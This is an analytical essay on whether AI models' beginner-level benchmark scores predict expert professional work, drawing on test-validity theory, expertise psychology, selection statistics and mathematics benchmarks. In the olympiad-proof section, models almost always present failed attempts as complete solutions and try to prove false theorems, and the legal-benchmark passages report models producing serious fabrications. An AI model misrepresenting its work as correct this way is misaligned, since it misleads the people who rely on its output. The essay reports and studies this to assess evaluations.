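# Whether beginner-level benchmark scores predict expert professional performance of AI models

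## What it means for a beginner-level score to predict expert work

Developers, buyers and journalists often judge language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar services, by tests written for learners, such as school mathematics, short programming exercises, and licensing exams in law and medicine. They use the scores to infer how well these models, or their successors, would do the work of an experienced professional. Much of the disagreement about this inference arises because people use "predict" in different senses.

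In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4, then its newest model, had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, which American law graduates take before they may practise. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* consists of 120 whole legal assignments. In early December 2026 the best model on it, a version built for legal work, completed 20.8% of them without a fault. OpenAI's best general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 15.0%.

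Two articles in the bar examiners' own magazine suggest that GPT-4's pass on the bar exam is weak grounds for predicting how well it would practice law. *Reflections on Bar Examining*, by the measurement theorist Michael Kane, says that licensure does not "claim to predict how well candidates will perform if admitted to practice". Licensure certifies that newcomers have met basic requirements, which include a suitable education and evidence of good character as well as the exam. *The Purpose of the Bar Exam* (Case, 2009) argues that predicting success as a lawyer is not a reasonable goal for the exam, because a prediction needs a measurable outcome. Law school admission tests can be compared with first-year grades, but there is no agreed, measurable definition of competence in legal practice. GPT-4 had therefore met one of several requirements, on an exam that its own experts did not regard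 as a predictor of how well people would practice.

### Terms and statistics

Developers build a language model by training a program on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then training it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The model becomes an agent when it has tools, such as a file editor, and is allowed to work through many steps on its own.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to the late 1980s, when, after years of unmet promises, the US defence research agency DARPA began to judge projects by their results on shared problems with held-back test data. One of the paper's examples is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that drove research for years. Current methods read about 99.87% of the digits correctly,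 so the test no longer separates good methods from better ones, which researchers call saturation.

Longer work needs a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader checks one by one, and the score depends heavily on how the checks are combined. GPT-6.2 Astra met 93.8% of the individual criteria on the legal benchmark but scored 15.0%. That score is close to an all-pass score, the share of assignments on which every criterion is met, except that an assignment also fails if it contains a seriously misleading fabrication. Most of the gap between the two figures comes from requiring every criterion to be met. *Parthenon Law* (2026), a study of legal agents, gives the median length of a rubric in the public version of the benchmark as 57 criteria. A model that met each criterion with a probability of 94%, independently of the rest, would meet all 57 about 3% of the time. The actual score is higher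 because missed criteria cluster in the same assignments.

A human baseline is the score of people who did the same tasks under stated conditions. On the hardest 198 questions of GPQA, a science test, Artificial Analysis lists 65% for experts with doctorates and 34% for skilled non-experts who could search the web. The non-expert score is as useful as the expert score because it shows that web search does not replace expert training.

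The correlation coefficient, r, expresses how closely two sets of scores move together. If each model has a score x on one test and y on another,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The value runs from −1, when one score falls in step as the other rises, through 0 to 1. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in one score that a straight line through the other accounts for, so an r of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained. Note what r leaves out. If every model scored exactly 60 points lower on a professional test than on a school test, r would be a perfect 1.

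### Forecast, ranking and level

A government planning for the next five years needs to know whether the best models' success on beginner tests predicts expert performance by later models (the forecast question). A law firm choosing between two products on sale today needs to know whether, among models released at about the same time, those with better beginner scores also do better professional work (the ranking question). Anyone who reads that a model "passed the bar exam" and pictures a young lawyer is assuming that a score shows the same competence in a model as in a person. Whether that is true is the level question.

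The answers can differ. In a hypothetical example with four models, two from each of two years, a person who scores 75% on the beginner test completes 40% of the professional assignments.

| Year | Beginner test | Professional assignments |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A 70%, B 75% | A 5%, B 3% |
| 2026 | C 97%, D 98% | C 90%, D 84% |

The answer to the forecast question is yes, because an observer who took the beginner scores in 2023 as a sign of later progress was right. The answer to the ranking question is no, because in both years the model with the better beginner score did worse at the professional work. The level question also gets a no, because B matched the person on the test but completed 3% of the assignments, while the person completed 40%.

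The correlation across all four models (r = 0.98) arises almost entirely because both scores rise in newer models, so it is not strong evidence that the beginner test picks out good professionals. Statisticians would call this confounding by release date, and it is the most common way to mistake a yes to the forecast question for a yes to the ranking question. The opposite error, missing a real relation, is also possible. C and D differ by a single point on the beginner test, and even a real relation between the two abilities would be hard to see in so narrow a range. This weakening of a correlation is called range restriction, and saturated tests routinely produce it.

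ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, was for years the main benchmark for programs that classify images. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that when researchers rebuilt it in 2019 with new pictures collected in the same way, the programs scored about 11% to 14% worse but ranked in the same order. They conclude that ImageNet supports claims about rankings far better than claims about absolute performance.

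Even the ranking of today's language models can change between two runs of the same legal benchmark. In Artificial Analysis's version, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Alibaba's Qwen4 Max, 15.0% to 9.4%. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a separate run with different judges and different software around the models, Qwen4 Max leads, 21.25% to 16.25%. This is probably partly because only Artificial Analysis disqualifies assignments with serious fabrications, and Qwen4 Max produced about six times as many of these as GPT-6.2 Astra.

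Examiners can infer a good deal from a correct answer to a hard question because people mostly find the same tasks hard. Someone who can draft a merger agreement, for example, can also find the right file. Models may not share this order of difficulty. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's remark that computers reach adult level at checkers more easily than they match a one-year-old's perception and movement. Where a model's order of difficulty differs from the human one, a pass mark set for people no longer indicates the abilities it would in a person.

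### From answers to decisions

Kane treats validity as a property of the claims people base on a test score. To find the weak point in such a claim, Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* proposes writing it out as an argument and checking each step. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for medical educators, describes the usual steps: from an observed performance to a score, from the score to performance in the test setting generally, from there to real-life performance, and from real-life performance to a decision. *The interpretation-use argument* points out that Kane offered these steps as examples and "not as a checklist", but they fit language models well.

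Professional work is harder to score than a multiple-choice exam. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 25 public tasks from a software benchmark. In 13 of them, a program could corrupt the data it was supposed to deliver and still pass every test. For one task, the tests confirmed that a file existed and was not empty but never compared its contents with the source.

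Generalization is the step from this score to all similar questions. It requires a sample that is large enough and representative of the questions of interest, and a model that has not seen the test questions before. Training data sometimes contains test questions or close copies of them, which is called contamination, and published exams are especially prone to it. A small sample also makes a score less precise. A pass rate of 20% on 120 assignments has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points, so chance alone might account for Qwen4 Max's five-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra on Vals AI's list.

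Extrapolation is the step from performance on a test to performance at work. A bar exam question supplies the facts, takes minutes and has an answer key, whereas a client's matter starts as a pile of documents, some of them irrelevant, and ends in a product that another lawyer must be able to use. The decision to buy, deploy or regulate a model is a further step, and it depends on how serious the model's errors are as well as how many it makes. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), on which the strongest model fully answered 42.9% of the research questions, warns that its results do not clear any model for unsupervised legal work.

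Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Kane, compare the steps to the spans of a bridge and say that one failed span can bring down the inference even if the others hold. For beginner-level tests, the doubtful step is extrapolation. Researchers can repair a scoring rule and check generalization by writing new questions, but even a carefully made exam can't by itself show that performance on it carries over to a law office.

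Showing that a beginner-level score predicts expert work requires a separate measurement of that work, which is easier to get for models than for people. Case complained that nobody could measure the later performance of people who passed the bar exam. Those who fail never practise, which also restricts the range of scores that can be compared with performance. A researcher can give every model, including those that failed the exam, a set of expert assignments as well. The assignments are still a benchmark with its own scoring step, so they narrow the gap between exam scores and professional performance but don't close it.

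### The first step fallacy

The oldest objection to extrapolating from early success in artificial intelligence comes from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who called this the first step fallacy in the 1960s. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the idea half a century later. Mitchell quotes his definition of the fallacy as the claim that researchers have been inching along a continuum that ends in true AI, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

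The objection is about logic, and the goal may still be reachable. An early success does not by itself show that further progress of the same kind leads to the goal, and until someone has shown that it does, calling the success "closer" to the goal has no meaning. In Kane's terms, anyone who commits the fallacy has assumed the extrapolation step.

Over the past decade, models have passed school tests, then harder tests, then tests closer to paid work. This trend is evidence that continued progress leads to expert work if the tests increasingly resemble that work and success on each has regularly preceded success on the next. Increasing difficulty alone is not enough, because tests can get harder without getting closer to expert work. A rising score on one beginner test is much weaker evidence, and once the test saturates, it provides no evidence of further progress.

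Seymour Papert, a computer scientist at MIT, argued about this with Dreyfus in 1968, long before Dreyfus retold it. Dreyfus had claimed that translation, game playing, pattern recognition and problem solving all showed "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" (quoted in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, 2018). In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) answered that there was no stagnation, that Dreyfus had relied on the earliest programs, and that whether computers can play chess is a question of degree. He added that failures on small machines were little evidence about machines with a thousand or a million times the capacity. Papert had arranged for Dreyfus to play a new chess program, which won easily. If Dreyfus replied that the program was still no champion, Papert argued, then the boundary he had called near could lie beyond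 most human players, and nobody could tell from his claim where to stop.

Papert has largely been proved right about what digital computers can do. Mitchell lists translation, image recognition and game playing among the advances of deep learning, and these are much the same fields that Dreyfus had thought stuck. But these fields did not all advance by the same method. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 through what Papert expected, more capacity and better-engineered search, but this did not lead to advances outside chess. Translation improved through neural networks trained on data, a different method from the programs of the 1960s. Progress has been continuous far more reliably within one task than from one task to another, and predicting professional performance from an exam score means inferring from one task to another. Papert also did not believe that narrow success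 was enough. He wrote that a program that does one thing well is at best like an idiot savant.

A newer form of the objection concerns how developers now train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or another model grades the attempt, and training strengthens whatever earned the better grade. This works best where grading is easy and reliable, as with mathematics answers, code that passes tests and exam questions. It clearly raises scores on the tasks developers train on. The worry is that it also raises scores on all other easily graded tasks, including tests no developer trained on, while judgement, initiative and a sense of what matters improve more slowly. Because benchmarks sample what is easy to measure, using them to predict performance on the rest of a job would then give too optimistic a forecast, however many benchmarks it included. People who do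 well on the measured part tend to do well on the rest too, because the years that prepare someone for a hard exam usually develop many of the other skills the job needs.

The objection that benchmarks leave part of expert work unmeasured is serious, but it can become what Papert complained of, a demand for one more proof each time a proof arrives. Critics can always point to whatever researchers have not yet learned to grade. The objection has content only if it predicts something, for instance that models will do much worse than their older scores suggest on a new professional test of work nobody had graded before.

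The legal benchmark, built by the legal software company Harvey, was such a test. In May 2026, Harvey found that the best model completed 7.1% of the assignments (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*), roughly what one would expect if the objection is right. Scores have since risen quickly. On Artificial Analysis's later version of the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 8.6%, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 15.0%. The rise could reflect general ability extending to legal work. It could also reflect developers improving their models on this particular task once it had a grader, since Grupen and colleagues had announced in May that they would work with model developers to raise the scores.

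## How people move from novice to expert, and whether early scores foretell it

People trust beginner tests because good students often become good professionals. Psychologists have studied this link in two ways. Some compare novices with experts to find out what changes as skill grows, which shows whether a beginner test measures anything that experts still rely on. Others follow large groups of people and calculate how well their early scores predicted their later performance.

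### What changes with skill

The best-known description of the path to expertise is by Hubert Dreyfus, the critic of early artificial intelligence, and his brother Stuart. In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980), they argued that learners begin with abstract rules and rely increasingly on experience of concrete situations. The US Air Force paid for the work, and several of its examples come from flying.

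*The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Stuart Dreyfus, 2004) illustrates the stages with driving. A novice follows rules that take no experience to apply, such as shifting to second gear when the speedometer needle points to 10. A driver who knows only this rule stalls on hills. An advanced beginner also listens for the engine straining or racing, sounds that no list of features can fully describe. With more experience the cues become too many to follow, so a competent driver chooses a goal and ignores whatever does not serve it. On a curved freeway exit, the competent driver watches speed instead of gears, then works out whether to brake. A proficient driver feels at once that the car is going too fast but still has to decide what to do about it, while an expert lifts off the accelerator without having to decide.

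The 1980 version of the list has no advanced beginner stage and ends with mastery, a state of complete absorption in the task. Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) restored mastery as a sixth stage in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*.

If this stage model is right, a written exam for learners mostly tests the first two stages, because rules and lists of features are easiest for examiners to mark. The skill that distinguishes experts, seeing which of many cues matter, would hardly affect the score.

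The brothers' evidence was mainly people's descriptions of their own experience, including interviews with pilots and a scholar's account of learning to improvise jazz. They distrusted laboratory experiments, partly because of a study of judges. The judges followed the published guidelines on bail and sentencing when they knew psychologists were studying them, but in court they relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers.

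They also cited a logic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and the solver must choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, and most people get it wrong. In a later experiment, 7 of 24 people solved a version with arbitrary symbols, but 22 of the same 24 solved it when the puzzle used envelopes and the rule was that a sealed letter needs a fivepenny stamp. The logic was the same, so a score on the abstract version would have badly understated what these people could do with familiar material.

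Evidence for the stages is thin. Gobet and Chassy, in *Expertise and Intuition*, point out that people are often expert in one part of a field and less fluent in another, so a stage can at most describe how someone handles a particular kind of task. Peña (2010), in *The Dreyfus model of clinical problem-solving skills acquisition*, complained that physicians were accepting the model almost without debate. Baltes and Diehl (2018), in *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise*, built a theory of programming skill from a survey of 335 developers. Their theory has no discrete stages and describes gradual improvement through repetition and correction. They also found that developers with more years of experience do not necessarily rate their own expertise higher.

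Researchers disagree more sharply about whether experts still reason step by step. Gobet argued that the Dreyfus model leaves experts no room for search or analysis. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) called this a caricature in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*. They said the claim that experts don't solve problems applied only "when things are proceeding normally", and that the Dreyfus brothers had described chess masters calculating ahead when unsure. Gobet (2018) replied that the brothers had said both that experts calculate in abnormal situations and that they don't, without explaining when each applies.

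Chess offers some evidence on how far experts rely on fast judgement. The Dreyfus brothers had an international master, Julio Kaplan, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read aloud, and he still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. Gobet and Chassy object that nobody reported how much weaker the opponent was, and they cite larger controlled experiments in which a demanding second task clearly worsened players' moves. But results in speed chess, at about 5 seconds a move, have a correlation of 0.9 with ratings from ordinary games, at about 180 seconds a move, so the two share 81% of their variance. Fast judgement therefore accounts for most of the difference between stronger and weaker players, though thinking longer still improves the moves.

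Herbert Simon, who opposed Dreyfus on artificial intelligence, agreed that expert intuition is fast and takes years of practice, but explained it more simply. In the account he developed with William Chase in 1973, experts have the same mental limits as novices. They can attend to one thing at a time and hold only a few items in short-term memory. With practice, they gain a large store of familiar patterns, or chunks, many of them linked to an action. For example, a certain arrangement of pawns in front of the king brings to mind a bishop sacrifice. A chess master who sees a position for five seconds can rebuild it almost perfectly by remembering a handful of chunks instead of two dozen separate pieces. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, most of this advantage disappeared.

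Chunking explains why skill in one field transfers so poorly to others, and why a beginner's score can predict later performance in the same field fairly well. Beginners and experts both rely on learned patterns, and people who learn patterns quickly at first may well keep doing so. But the theory does not imply that the patterns needed to do well on a school test are the ones a professional needs.

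In 1981 Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked novices and experts to sort physics textbook problems into groups. Novices grouped problems that looked alike, such as those with an inclined plane. Experts grouped problems that call for the same principle, such as the conservation of energy, even when the drawings looked different. Gobet and Chassy note that this poses a problem for the Dreyfus model, because the experts thought more abstractly than the novices. It also poses a problem for examiners, because a student who has matched the drawing to a familiar one and a student who has understood the principle can give the same correct answer to a routine question. Only an unfamiliar problem will distinguish them.

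When psychologists ask people to read a patient's case and write down what they remember, advanced medical students typically recall more than both beginners and experienced physicians, even though diagnoses keep improving with experience. Henk Schmidt and Henny Boshuizen, who studied this "intermediate effect" in the early 1990s, explained it by the way knowledge becomes compressed. A student works through the case finding by finding, while a physician recognizes a familiar condition and remembers fewer of the details that led to it. A test that counted remembered facts would therefore rank advanced students above specialists, and someone who saw only the scores of beginners and advanced students would wrongly expect specialists to score higher still.

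### How well early scores predict later performance

In 1988 the psychologist Phillip Ackerman showed that the abilities which predict performance on a task change as people practise it. General reasoning ability matters most at first, when people are still working out what to do. Speed at simple perceptual comparisons matters more as they become familiar with the task, and speed and accuracy of movement matter more once the skill is automatic. This pattern holds for tasks whose rules stay constant. General ability continues to matter in tasks that keep presenting new problems, as most professional work does at least in part.

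Charles Hulin, Rebecca Henry and Sharon Noon reviewed the evidence in 1990 and concluded that the correlation between a test and later performance generally falls as the interval between them grows. A simple model shows how fast this could happen. If each year's performance correlates at 0.9 with the next year's, and nothing else connects the years, then the correlation over k years is 0.9 to the power k, which is 0.59 after five years and 0.35 after ten. After a decade, the early score explains about 12% of the differences in performance between people.

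Gerald Barrett and colleagues disputed in 1992 what this decline meant for hiring. Correlations also fall when the weakest performers leave, which is range restriction again, or when supervisors' ratings become less reliable. In either case the test would be as good a sign of ability as before. The Dreyfus model and Ackerman's phases would both predict a slow decay, so it does not favour either explanation.

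The usual reference on hiring is now a 2022 reanalysis by Paul Sackett and colleagues. Firms hire only the better applicants, so researchers had long adjusted the correlations between hiring measures and job performance upward to allow for this range restriction. Sackett and colleagues argued that many of these corrections had no sound basis. Their estimate for tests of general cognitive ability was 0.31, down from the familiar 0.51. They estimated 0.33 for work samples, in which applicants do a piece of the job, 0.40 for tests of job knowledge and 0.42 for structured interviews. Other researchers have defended the older corrections, and the dispute is unresolved.

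Even the interview figure leaves more than 80% of the variation in job performance unexplained. A work sample resembles the job much more closely than a cognitive test does but predicts performance no better, partly because job performance here mostly means a supervisor's rating, which reflects effort, reliability and getting on with colleagues as well as skill. Comparisons of bar exam scores with lawyers' effectiveness, or of medical exam scores with patients' outcomes, are also limited because they include only people who passed, which narrows the range of scores.

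### Early stars and adult champions

A recent review of top performers challenges the use of early scores to predict adult performance. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (*Science*, December 2025), Güllich, Barth and colleagues reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 adults who had reached international top level, including Olympic athletes, Nobel laureates, leading chess players and famous composers, to find out whether outstanding young performers and outstanding adult performers are the same people.

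The best young performers and the best adult performers are mostly different people. Among athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 82% never did so as seniors, and 72% of those who competed internationally as seniors had not done so as juniors. A review that combined the two percentages found that nearly 90% of the athletes in the two groups were different people. The share was about the same for chess players ranked in the world's top ten under 14 and as adults, and for top school pupils and top university students in Britain.

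They also compared the very best adults with those just below them. Chess players who reached the world's top three had peak ratings averaging 48 points higher than those of players ranked fourth to tenth, but their ratings at age 14 had averaged 62 points lower. Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry ranked lower in citations early in their careers than nominees who never won. World-class athletes started their main sport later than national-class athletes, practised it less and spent more time on other sports. Across fields, the very best had practised more widely early on than those just below them, by 0.39 to 0.58 standard deviations.

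Güllich and colleagues suggest that people who try several fields are more likely to find the one that suits them, learn how to learn, or avoid burnout and injury. They advise training programmes not to choose young people on top early performance alone, but to look for those who are above average and have also practised other disciplines.

The same review also reports a seemingly opposite result, that better early performance goes with better later performance among young people and among adults below the highest level. The studies behind this result cover more than 1.1 million participants. Athletes who reached an international junior championship were also far more likely than other athletes to reach a senior one, with an odds ratio of about 49.

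#### Why both results can be true

The following invented example fits both the review's percentages and its odds ratio. Of 100,000 young athletes, 950 reach an international junior championship.

| | Reached senior international level | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| International juniors | 171 | 779 | 950 |
| All other young athletes | 438 | 98,612 | 99,050 |
| Total | 609 | 99,391 | 100,000 |

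Of the 950 international juniors, 779 never reach senior international level, and 438 of the 609 adult internationals were not international juniors. Yet an international junior had an 18% chance of reaching that level, about 41 times the 0.44% chance of any other young athlete. The review describes its figure of 49 as a ratio of likelihoods, but it is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which is somewhat higher. The other athletes produce more adult internationals only because there are about a hundred times as many of them. A federation that trained only its 950 international juniors would miss 72% of its future internationals, but anyone who had to bet on one teenager should still choose from the 950.

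The figure of nearly 90% is less surprising given how the reviewers calculated it. They divided the number of people in both groups by the number in either. In the table that is 171 out of 1,388, or 12%, so 88% are "different people". Unequal group sizes push the figure up further. The reviewers report that children in the top 1% for cognitive ability and adults in the top 5% for earnings are 99% different people. Even if all those children had gone on to earn a top-5% salary, the two groups would still have been 80% different, because the second is five times as large.

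A good predictor would also produce a high percentage. Suppose early and adult performance each follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5, which is stronger than any of Sackett's figures. Then about 13% of the people in the early top 1% would be in the adult top 1%. That is 13 times what chance would give, yet 93% of the people in either group would be in only one of them. *Why the tails come apart* gives similar examples from sport, noting that thousands of American men are taller than the average professional basketball player but do not play professionally, and that the players with the fastest serves ever recorded are not the best tennis players of their time.

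So the lack of overlap does not show that early performance predicts poorly. The negative relation among the very best needs a different explanation.

#### Can selection alone reverse a correlation?

Several critics think that selection can explain the reversal among the elite. Punditokraterne's blog post *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes the researcher Michel Nivard, who wrote that early and adult performance are positively correlated in the whole population and that the reversal among the elite "is the mechanical consequence of selection". Alex Dimakis, whose comments appear in the blog post *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of statistical fallacies*, gave the example of actors. If looks and talent are unrelated, but an actor needs a lot of one or the other to succeed, successful actors who are less good-looking will tend to be more talented. Statisticians call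 this Berkson's paradox.

Güllich and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They wrote that a narrow range of performance might hide a positive relation but would not turn it negative.

Which side is right depends on how people enter the elite. In the same population, with a correlation of 0.5 between early and adult performance, the correlation among the top 1% by adult performance shrinks to about 0.18 but remains positive, as Güllich and colleagues say. If entry instead depends equally on early and adult performance, the correlation among the top 1% is about −0.55, because people with weaker early records needed better adult ones to get in. The actors example is of this second kind, since both qualities help decide who succeeds.

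The second kind of selection is plausible for some of the review's groups. A scientist may be nominated for a Nobel Prize partly because of an early reputation, and an athlete may reach national level partly because a youth squad provided coaching and money. It is less plausible in chess, because the rankings depend only on adult results. But the chess comparison includes only 24 players, 15 who reached the top three and 9 who did not, so a difference of 62 points at age 14 could easily be due to chance.

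*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint on selection in expertise research, adds that people can reach the top in more than one way, which can also create trade-offs among those who succeed. Its simulations, and data following chess players and athletes over time, show that results depend strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* describes an older version of the problem, in which some psychologists found little relation between cognitive ability and skill among experts and concluded that ability plays no part in becoming an expert.

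These criticisms undermine the causal reading of the findings, but they don't make the descriptive findings wrong. *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* (2026), a Rutgers guide for parents, warns that a negative correlation among elite athletes does not show that early success is harmful. The blog post that carried Dimakis's criticism was later updated to say that it had been unfair to attack the review for presenting interesting data, though the update still expressed scepticism about the review's claim to have found widespread, possibly universal principles.

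### Why the human figures may not carry over to models

In a simple model, exam scores and job performance correlate because both depend on a shared quality, which for people is some mixture of ability, effort and years of training. If exam scores correlate with that quality at a, job performance correlates with it at b, and the two have nothing else in common, then exam scores and job performance correlate at a × b. Values of 0.8 and 0.5 would give 0.4, about the figure for a test of job knowledge. There is no reason to expect the same a or b for language models. If training on easily graded tasks raises exam scores more than it improves judgement, the worry raised earlier about reinforcement learning, then a falls.

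People can cram for an exam, but they do so under limits that make the result informative. They have a few years, a small short-term memory and no way to learn a field's vocabulary without meeting many of its problems. A young doctor who can list a drug's side effects has probably also spent time on wards and in lectures. A language model learns from more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, and it can take in a very long document at once. Its recall of the same side effects is useful but is much weaker evidence of what else it can do. The intermediate effect also depends on human memory, so a model that reproduces every detail of a case might be working like a student, or in a way no human physician does.

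People also lose skills they don't use, so a professional who can still pass a beginner's exam has usually kept using the basics. Brooke Macnamara, one of the reviewers of elite performance, is now studying whether surgeons and radiologists who rely on AI tools lose skill, according to Hoffa's *Purdue psychological sciences researcher explores factors behind peak — and poor — performance*. A model's stored knowledge stays as it was when training ended. The decay in prediction that Hulin and colleagues described also has no direct counterpart for a single model, because the model does not keep learning at its own pace for ten years after the exam. The forecast question is about its successor, which is a different model with different training.

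Chess gives the clearest evidence that a machine can become expert while skipping stages that every human expert has gone through. Hubert Dreyfus thought that programs which search through possible moves could not play at expert level, because experts need to grasp the whole position. Deep Blue's victory by search proved him wrong, and Gobet and Chassy add that machines exposed weaknesses in human play. Textbooks treat the ending of king and queen against king and rook as elementary, but leading grandmasters took on average four times as many moves to win it as a computer's complete analysis showed they needed.

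Macnamara also asks whether practice in several related areas would help autonomous systems, as it seems to help people. The question is still open, and data on people cannot answer it.

So a correlation of 0.31 or 0.40 between a test and job performance in people cannot be applied to models, and researchers have to measure the relation for models separately. Comparisons of novices and experts are still a useful source of tests, such as problems that look alike but need different principles, or cases with far more information than anyone needs. School questions rarely involve these difficulties, and a model's results on such tests can be compared with its exam scores.

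The statistical warnings apply fully to AI models because they do not depend on who or what takes the test. Looking only at the five best models on a leaderboard can hide or even reverse a real relation between beginner scores and professional work, while the same scores still predict that work quite well across all released models.

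## Mathematics: from school problems to research proofs

Mathematics has the longest record of language models moving from learners' tests to professional work. In 2021 the best model failed almost half the word problems in a school test, and in 2026 models proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. The table shows roughly when the best models neared the top score on each kind of test.

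| Test | Task | Who can normally do it | Best models near the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Word problems with several steps of arithmetic | Bright middle-school pupils | 2023 |
| MATH | Competition problems with a final answer | High-school students who train for competitions | End of 2024 |
| AIME | Harder competition problems with a whole-number answer | A handful of the best high-school students | Spring 2025 |
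| Olympiad proofs | Complete written proofs | Members of national teams | July 2025 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Advanced problems with a checkable answer | Researchers, in hours or days | June 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level problems with a checkable answer | Specialists, in days or weeks | September 2026 |
| Open problems | Proofs that nobody has found | Nobody so far | Not reached |

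Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that children aged nine to twelve scored 60% on GSM8K, OpenAI's benchmark of grade-school math problems, while OpenAI's model scored 55%. Two years later, the company's top model passed easily. Competition problems remained difficult for about another eighteen months. On the hardest questions of one high-school test, OpenAI's best model scored 23% in mid-2023 and 95% at the end of 2024. Between those dates, the company introduced its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

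The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has fifteen questions, and each answer is a whole number below 1,000. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, took it in his last year of high school and was one of nine students out of 8,586 to get a perfect score. A few months into 2025, the best models were close to a perfect score.

### Answers without proofs

American students who do well on the AIME can qualify for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which sets six problems and requires a full proof of each. A high AIME score therefore suggests that a person has a chance at writing proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true of models. They began within hours of the release of the March 2025 problems and eventually ran eleven models four times on each problem. Two judges graded each proof out of seven points.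 All the judges had been on a national olympiad team or had reached the last stage of selection for one.

Seven of the eleven models scored under 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. The best result, 30%, came from a version of DeepSeek-R1 released two months after the contest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released around the time of the contest, scored about 25%. o3-mini, which had a reputation as one of the best reasoners, came last with 0.9 points out of 42.

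Human competitors usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always presented their attempts as solutions. Petrov and colleagues noted only two exceptions, both by OpenAI's o3. Some errors appeared to come from training, in which developers teach models to put the final answer in a box so that a program can find it and reward it if it is correct. QwQ, for example, correctly worked out that the solution to one problem was all the even numbers, but boxed only the number 2.

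At the time, an AIME score that would indicate a promising proof-writer among students clearly did not indicate one among these models. Petrov and colleagues thought existing training methods might be insufficient for work that needs detailed logical precision, and they called for "significant advances" in reasoning and proof generation.

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Of the more than 600 human entrants, 67 won gold. The model worked without tools in two sessions of four and a half hours, and three former medallists graded its proofs. Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal result for its own system the same month. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, prediction markets had put the chance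 of an AI winning gold in 2025 at under 20%, though the markets' terms were slightly stricter.

So the March result was good evidence about what AIME scores meant for models at the time, but poor evidence about later models. The two results are not quite comparable, since OpenAI's model was an unreleased system that used a great deal of computing power, while Petrov and colleagues had tested products on sale. But products later caught up. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from Petrov's research group, reports scores of 95% for GPT-5.4 and 98% for its successor, GPT-5.5, on the March 2026 USAMO.

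One part of the 2025 gap, recognizing false theorems, closed more slowly. The group took 87 statements from the abstracts of new research papers, altered each to make it false, and asked models to prove it. GPT-5.4, which scored 95% on olympiad proofs, declined or spotted the error only 38% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 72% of the time, and most of the other models did so less than 20% of the time. A student who could write olympiad proofs that well would be expected to reject false theorems far more often, so even in May 2026 an excellent olympiad score did not imply the same abilities in a model as in a person.

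### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath to stay challenging for longer than competition problems. Mathematicians wrote the questions, and models submit their answers as short programs that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a researcher in the right branch of mathematics would need several hours for a typical problem and several days for the hardest.

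Tier 4, the hardest set of FrontierMath problems, appeared in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of it. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. By June, Claude Fable 5 had scored 88% on Tier 4 and 87% on the easier tiers, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 unpublished problems. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had also solved the last problem no AI had solved before, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

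Part of the jump in scores in mid-2026 comes from repairs to the test. In June, Epoch AI corrected twelve of the original fifty Tier 4 problems and removed seven. A model that had solved a faulty problem may have received no credit for it, so the earlier scores are probably too low.

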